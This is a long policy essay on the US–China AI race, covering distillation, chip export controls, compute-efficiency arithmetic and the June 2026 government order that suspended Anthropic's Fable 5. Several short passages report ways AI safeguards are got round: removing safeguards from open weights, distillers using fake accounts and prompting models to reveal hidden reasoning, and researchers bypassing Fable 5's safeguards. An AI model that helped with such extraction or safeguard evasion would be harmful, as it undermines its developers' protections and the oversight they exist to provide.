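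Open weights transfer the most capability, because the recipient gets a working model and can remove its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A ban on publishing them would change little in the United States, where labs already keep their strongest models closed. Open weights also bring capabilities into the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that presented an advanced model as its own when it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with some further training.

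A government acting alone could probably achieve the most against theft, since the companies and their servers are on its own territory. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. That size makes theft easier to prevent. Four terabytes take about nine hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about a year if the lab limits traffic leaving the servers to one megabit per second. A traffic limit won't protect a better training method, however, because the secret behind it may fit in a single sentence.

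Toner lists several kinds of theft. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model. Toner also cites the 2024 RAND study, which found that labs could make many security improvements immediately but would need years of investment to resist the most sophisticated attackers.

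Researchers carry secrets in their heads when they change employers. A government can prosecute them for taking files, but it can hardly stop them from using what they have learnt. Beijing reportedly holds the passports of some DeepSeek staff. An open economy has to rely mostly on making researchers want to stay. The economics blog Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese AI talent out of the country.

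Distillation is harder to prevent, because it trains a model on the same answers that companies sell to their customers. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese firms whose distillation amounts to theft and add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. But firms can hide who they are. Anthropic detected three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation.

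Even a small number of answers can be useful for distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model further, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). If Anthropic had blocked 99% of those 16 million interactions, the remaining 160,000 would still be about 32 times the number of answers the Shanghai team used. A company can stop distillation completely only by keeping the model off the market and giving up the revenue from it.

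### The arithmetic of falling cost

Even if a government closed all these channels, rivals could still develop the same capabilities on their own, because a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved.

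*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the part due to algorithms, which is the sixfold yearly improvement mentioned earlier. It puts many models on one scale of capability and assumes that, for a given training method, a model's score C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. At the frontier, b has risen by about 0.297 a year. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. So the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of

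exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If a rival has less compute than the leader, and the same efficiency gains reach both, the time it needs to match a model the leader has already trained is

time in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

A country with one ninth of the leader's compute would lag by ln 9 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.2 years. The United States as a whole has roughly nine times as much compute as China, but the ratio between their leading labs is about 3.5.

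| Yearly fall in compute needed | Rival with 1/9 of the compute | Rival with 1/3.5 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 9-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

These times are very rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range from 1 to 50 for the yearly gain, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold gain. A gain of 1 would mean that algorithms don't improve at all, so a rival with a fixed amount of compute would never catch up. But rivals also buy chips, and if the rival with one ninth of the compute doubled its compute every year, it would catch up in about 11 months instead of 15.

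The estimate also comes from frontier models, which are mostly American. Some of the rival's gains therefore come from the leader, even if the rival never copies a model, and those gains would shrink if the leader slowed down. If the gain fell from sixfold to threefold a year as a result, the rival would need two years instead of 1.2.

Pilz and colleagues add that efficiency gains also help leaders. They distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from the compute they already have. While a rival works towards last year's best model, the leader can use the same improvements and its larger stock of chips to train a better one. If both sides receive the same gains and their compute grows equally fast, the rival stays the same number of months behind. The leader can extend its lead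 with methods it keeps secret. Falling costs alone therefore don't let a rival overtake a leader that keeps developing AI.

The leader's progress is less reassuring when a fixed level of capability is enough to cause harm. A criminal who can break into a hospital's network with last year's model does not need a newer one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to build defences before the older capability spreads, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

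### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see).

A week later, government testers at UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models in hacking. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did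 so with about 20 of the flaws.

Estimates of the general gap differ just as much. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes that combine many benchmarks, one from the company Artificial Analysis and one from Epoch AI.

| Who estimates | What they compare | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and public US models | about 1.5 months |
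| Graylin | Leading Chinese and US models, spring 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 and public US models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | about 8 months |

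Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that the list had no tests of hacking or long documents and no serious mathematics. Agent tasks and short coding tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong, make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general ability, though a company that only wants a cheap coding assistant might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

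Graylin's estimate of two to three months is less convincing. He supports it partly with rankings of the most-used models, but people choose models for their price as well as their ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, puts the model at least four months behind and more likely six, and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also notes that progress has sped up, so a month's lag now means a larger difference in ability than it used to. The gap could therefore shrink in months while the difference in ability stayed the same or grew.

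All the estimates in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Somebody considering a halt needs to know how long Chinese labs would take to reach the current American level. In July, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and projected that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. Extending the steeper trend of Moonshot's models gives about nine months. Both forecasts assume that Chinese labs keep improving at their recent pace, which they might not do if American labs stopped.

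Public release dates also understate the lead. According to Noahpinion, Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January and began using it internally in February. It did not release Mythos Preview until April, and then only to selected organisations. If counted from January, scaling01's 11-month gap becomes about 14 months. Anthropic has also said it has better models it hasn't released. The gap between open and closed public models is the right one for judging the availability date, but the frontier pace depends on the larger gap that includes models only their developers can use.

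The measured gaps are mostly shorter than the 15 months that the arithmetic gives for a rival with one ninth of the compute. Copying could explain the shorter gaps, but so could a smaller compute ratio. With the ratio of 3.5 between leading labs, the same formula gives about eight months, or about six if the rival doubles its compute every year. A gap of four to eight months is therefore consistent with Chinese labs depending heavily on American models or hardly at all.

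### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

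The agencies say that, starting in mid-2025, Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. In some requests, they allegedly asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover reasoning that its developer keeps hidden. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

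China's commerce ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and threatened countermeasures, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry called distillation a common practice and accused the United States of double standards. In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That claim is hard to check because Chinese developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, as Graylin points out, while an American company can look for suspicious patterns in its customers' requests. American labs may also have less need to distil, since they can read the Chinese labs' papers.

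The important disagreement is about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The Associated Press quoted Bessent as saying on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of them have an obvious interest in their answers. Toner and Chan, who are further from the dispute, both told Congress in April that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Toner thought it unlikely to be even the primary factor. She explained that it cannot reproduce a whole model but lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying data.

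They testified before the September advisory, but the advisory's new details mostly cover how much the companies copied and how they hid it, and a company can copy a great deal without gaining much. The documents that Reuters reviewed also describe many projects to train small, specialised models, some for factories. These documents show that distillation spreads useful skills through the Chinese economy, but they are weaker evidence of whether Moonshot could build a frontier model without it.

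Since about August to October 2025, the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute, scaling01 finds. Several of the alleged campaigns began around then, which gives the officials some support. But scaling01 offers other explanations. Catching up may be easier than discovering something new, the labs may have trained for the skills the index tests, and the comparison uses the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

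Kimi K3's uneven results may be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if American companies refuse many hacking requests, since Moonshot would then have fewer good answers to copy, but Moonshot may instead have concentrated on coding. Distillation has probably helped Chinese labs a good deal, but there isn't enough public evidence to call it the main reason they are close behind.

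### What would settle it

It is easy to work out why the dependence that *America First* wants measured matters for a slowdown. Let d be the share of a follower's progress that depends on the leader. If the follower normally keeps pace with the leader and the leader then halts, the follower progresses at 1 − d of its usual speed, so

time to catch up = current gap ÷ (1 − d)

With a six-month gap, the follower needs six months to catch up if d is 0, 12 months if it is 0.5 and 24 months if it is 0.75. The earlier guess that Chinese labs would need 10–14 months to close such a gap implies that d is between 0.4 and 0.57. If the true value is closer to 0.1, the follower would catch up less than seven months after a halt.

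A lab could measure the part due to distillation by training a model twice with the same compute, once with American models' outputs in its data and once without. If the model trained without them scored 4 points lower on Epoch AI's index, the outputs would be worth about three and a half months of progress, since Moonshot's models have been gaining about 13.8 points a year. If the lab needed fresh outputs each year to keep this benefit, distillation would contribute about 0.29 to d. Chinese labs could run this experiment most accurately, but they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could try it on smaller open models, with permission from the American companies whose terms restrict such training.

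The experiment would not measure how much followers learn from seeing that an idea works. Researchers could estimate this by comparing how long Chinese labs take to match American advances when American companies publish their methods and when they keep them secret. They could also study what happens when an American company withholds a model.

Mythos Preview offers an imperfect test of whether Chinese progress depends on access to American models. Anthropic kept it from the public, and four months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Mythos 5, a later model in the same series as Mythos Preview. But on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai evidently made a lot of progress without public access to Mythos Preview. However, it could use the related Fable 5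 from June, and the American agencies say Z.ai was already distilling other models. In a cleaner test, American labs would hold back all their new models for several months while researchers watched whether Chinese progress slowed.

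## Whether control of chips gives one country a lasting hold

A lab that learns a new method from abroad still needs chips to use it. Chips are the part of AI development that a government can most easily control, because very few companies can make advanced ones. Electricity offers no such hold over China. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, according to Chhabra's testimony to the US Senate, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

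### A supply chain with few suppliers

American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Nvidia is the largest, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of these chips. It prints the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China.

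AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. Most of it comes from South Korea, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use. China can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Its factories can make fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, but they have trouble making them in large numbers. DUV machines also need regular servicing from their makers, so a ban on servicing would make even the machines China already has less effective.

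An ordinary export control covers goods that leave the country, so it would miss a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China. The United States gets around this with the foreign direct product rule. It requires an American licence for a foreign-made chip that meets three conditions:

1. The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
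2. Its performance is above a set level.
3. It is going to a country or company that the rule covers.

Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because the factories depend on American tools. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to manufacture it, TSMC needs an American licence, even if no American company takes part and the chip never enters the United States. In 2020 Washington applied an earlier version of the rule to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

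The rule works as long as foreign companies need American tools more than they need Chinese customers, and their governments cooperate. The first Trump administration had to persuade the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. If the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean government stopped cooperating, Washington could threaten that country's companies, but they would then have a reason to replace the American parts in their machines. Control of chips therefore belongs to a group of countries, of which the United States is the strongest. This control also depends on Taiwan's factories staying open and outside Chinese control.

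### Four years of controls and exceptions

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office, began restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A year later it closed loopholes and added more products and countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). It also began to require a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, and repeated this requirement in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and wrote new foreign direct product rules to hinder China's production of advanced chips.

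In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. The administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Chhabra urged the Senate to keep the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, out of China. Trump soon said approved Chinese customers could buy it.

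In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directed officials to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China one by one. The government would also collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

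Then the Chinese government held up the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. This fits poorly with Bessent's explanation, a few weeks later, that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

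### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. The export bureau decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Megaspeed, one of the companies that rented out chips this way, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to end the practice, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

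The administration acted by itself in November, with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their meeting left the dispute over chips unresolved. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally drafts such rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Bessent had said that Commerce stood in the way for months.

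With the November rule, the main American restrictions are these:

| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling AI chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever it operates | Needs a licence; officials consider the H200 case by case, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips |
| Supplying chips to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to such companies | Needs a licence |
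| Shipping AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Needs a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States |
| Manufacturing advanced chips for a designer that the US has not approved | The factory must presume they are restricted AI chips, and now has fewer ways to show otherwise |
| Supplying China with high-bandwidth memory or advanced chipmaking machines | Needs a licence; China can't legally get EUV machines |

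The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide extension of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s per data centre. The largest American training runs were already using about 100,000 chips when CSIS wrote its paper. A Chinese lab that wanted 100,000 H200s without a licence would have to spread them over more than 130 data centres.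 It couldn't link those data centres, because the rule would then count them as one.

That makes the rule a serious obstacle to training abroad, but a much smaller one to serving customers, which a company can do from many separate sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, expects Chinese labs to train at home and run their models overseas. If they have enough chips at home, the rule will limit how many customers they can serve more than it limits their research. The rule also applies only when the supplier knows what the chips are for. If Chinese firms can use resellers to hide their identity while distilling American models, as American agencies allege, they may be able to rent chips the same way.

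### Evidence that the controls work

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for tighter controls, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans. The analysis found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still hold steady or grow. It would stay the same if Nvidia's doubled and grow by half if Nvidia's tripled. But Huawei would fall further behind in either case, and Nvidia is only one of the American suppliers.

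These are forecasts from company plans, and other figures from Anthropic don't match them well. Chhabra, its head of national security, told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American designers probably produced about a hundred times as many chips. Multiplying those numbers puts Chinese output, in computing power, at about 0.25% of American output. The 4% figure is 16 times as large. The estimates cover different years and different sets of companies, and Huawei may have grown quickly, but the difference suggests that nobody outside China knows the country's output with any precision.

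Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese labs and gains if they can't get chips. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to keep the controls loose, arguing that American companies abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Better evidence for the controls comes from people in China who have no reason to praise them. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese labs who say a shortage of compute is a main constraint and blame export controls for it. In April 2025 Xi admitted to a shortage of "key core technologies".

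Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes. The earlier formula for falling training costs gives a similar answer. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a rival with 4% of the leader's compute would lag by about 22 months, and a rival with one ninth would lag by about 15. China wouldn't fall that far behind, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only source of chips. But by this estimate, even a near-complete cut-off might add months rather than decades to the American lead, as long as algorithms keep spreading.

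### Evidence that the hold is slipping

Four years into the controls, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, and for part of that time they have been catching up. This seems to count against the view that chips decide who leads. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs never had to do without American chips, because they bought some legally, rented some and smuggled others, and that distillation also helped them.

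There is good evidence of smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

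So the narrow gap is strong evidence that the controls have leaked, but only weak evidence that chips don't matter. Still, Anthropic's argument is rather convenient, because it supports the controls whether the gap widens (they are working) or narrows (they need tightening). The November rule offers a chance to test the argument, because Chinese labs should lose much of their rented compute in 2027. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. If the gap hasn't widened a year after the February deadline, and smuggling hasn't replaced the lost compute, the case that chips are the decisive input will look much weaker.

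China's own chips threaten this control more slowly. To reduce its companies' dependence on American technology, Beijing was willing to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong even though those companies needed more computing power. It is accepting slower AI development now to build a domestic chip industry that no foreign government can shut down. According to James, Chinese chips already dominate the home market. This is possible despite Huawei's tiny output because chips are scarce in China, so even a small number can be a large share of the market.

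Critics of the controls blame them for China's push to make its own chips. Beijing started its main subsidy programmes years before 2022, as Anthropic points out, but companies have more reason to buy an inferior Chinese chip when they can't rely on getting an American one. Washington's reversals may have given it the drawbacks of both selling chips and restricting them, because they let through enough to help Chinese labs but made the supply too unreliable for Beijing to depend on.

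Control of chips can't give a country a permanent hold, because the advantage has to be renewed every year. Smuggled chips stay in China, but they matter less as other countries build more. If leading American labs double their compute each year, a Chinese stock equal to half of one lab's compute today will equal only an eighth of it in two years. A government can therefore recover from earlier leaks by enforcing the controls well, but it can lose much of its advantage if it relaxes them for a year or two.

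### Slowing a rival and slowing the world

Even perfect controls would slow only China. In the earlier example of 100 units of AI development worldwide, suppose tighter controls cut China's part from 20 units to 12. If American labs buy the chips China can't have and use them to produce 8 more units, the world total stays at 100. If nobody else can use those chips, the total falls to 92. American labs set the frontier, so it doesn't slow in either case, and it probably speeds up in the first.

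Anthropic's paper describes the future the company hopes for, in which American labs are one to two years ahead in 2028, their lead is still growing, and their models are making sudden large advances. The paper argues that a close race makes companies skip safety precautions and governments reluctant to regulate, and that a longer lead would relieve that pressure. But the United States has led throughout the chip controls and its companies have not slowed down, so even with a longer lead, someone would still have to impose restraint.

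If the US government wanted to impose Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, the chip controls would help considerably. An American lab under the cap would fall slightly behind an uncapped Chinese rival, but that result changes if controls increase the American advantage. Anthropic cites a study projecting that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute under stronger restrictions, compared with Parrack's estimate of 9 times today. The table assumes that the leading American lab's advantage over its Chinese rival grows in proportion to the national advantage, and the last row shows what would happen if the lab's advantage doubled.

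| US compute relative to China's | Leading US lab's compute relative to its rival's | Capped US lab's speed relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3.5 times | 0.9 |
| 11 times | 4.3 times | 1.0 |
| 18 times | 7 times | 1.3 |

With 11 times the compute, the capped lab would just keep pace. The two national ratios come from different studies, so the exact point where the lab stops losing ground is only a rough estimate. But a fairly small improvement in the controls could determine whether a drastic slowdown would make the United States lose its lead.

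The controls would also need to stop American companies from moving abroad. The November rule lets companies with American headquarters take chips to the five newly restricted countries without a licence, as long as the exporter reports it. A lab that faced a cap at home could therefore train in Malaysia. Congress or the Commerce Department would have to remove that exemption or write the cap so that it also applied to American companies abroad.

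### What would show the hold weakening

The simplest indicator to watch is Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. Much of the American confidence rests on a forecast that this figure will fall to 2% in 2027, and a rise above 4% would show that the forecast was wrong. Large-scale Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory would matter more than a faster chip design, since China already has good designers. A working Chinese EUV machine would matter most because it would remove the bottleneck that China has found hardest to get around, though Chinese factories would still need years to make many chips with it.

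A Chinese lab could also train a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips. Several such models from different companies would prove that China could supply all its labs, though a single one would not. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is harder to interpret. If it keeps refusing American chips while its labs fall behind, it is accepting slower progress for the sake of independence. If the labs keep up anyway, it probably no longer needs those chips.

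Decisions made outside China could also weaken the hold. The Dutch government might let ASML service more of China's machines, or the US government might trade the controls away, as it partly did with the H200. Another US reversal could happen fastest of all these changes, since it needs no technical breakthrough.

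## What happened when governments blocked AI models

In June 2026 the US government used the body of law behind its chip controls, which restrict what foreign developers can buy, against a finished American model. The model became unavailable worldwide within hours. Italy had blocked ChatGPT three years earlier, though it had much less power over OpenAI. Both governments restricted who could use a model, so we can learn a good deal from these cases about controlling deployment, but very little about slowing development.

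### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government feared that people could use the model for cyberattacks.

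On a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its older models running.

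It did so because it could not tell which users were foreign. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people sign up for a cloud service with little more than an email address. They can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

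The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost the models too because of a gap in Anthropic's records. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the administration wanted the models offline for everybody. It had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily before it sent the letter. He reviews the other laws it might have used and finds none that gave it a clear and immediate power to stop Americans from using an American model. The shutdown is therefore better evidence that the government can get a model taken offline quickly than that it has the legal power to deny one to Americans. A company that checked its customers' passports could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.

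The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described it as grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a reason to play the problem down. But according to New York Times reporting that Christakis cites, some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If these accounts are right, the order did not delay access to the capability that worried the government, because people could still get it from other American models and a Chinese one.

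### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It had often sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

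Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in it. First, Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone, including British doctors and Japanese engineers. Second, it had to treat using a model as receiving an export. American law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), but only if somebody releases the technology. A Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release, which fits its older view that renting chips over the internet is not an export.

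The government could reply that foreigners can distil a model from its answers. The Harvard essay persuasively responds that the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer containing such information might therefore be an export. This would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. He also points out that the House would have had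 little need to vote on remote access in January if export law already covered it.

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, but some employees work with them directly. The government's strongest legal power may therefore be to stop foreign researchers at American labs from handling weights. Unlike a ban on customers, this could slow development. It would also be very damaging, because American labs depend on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that such a ban could remove some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

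Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted but did not settle whether the department had the power to issue it.

### How the order ended, and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what people ask a model to do. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

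The government also won some promises from Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the option of restoring the restrictions if it failed to do so. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary, so other companies could still, in theory, refuse what Anthropic had accepted under pressure.

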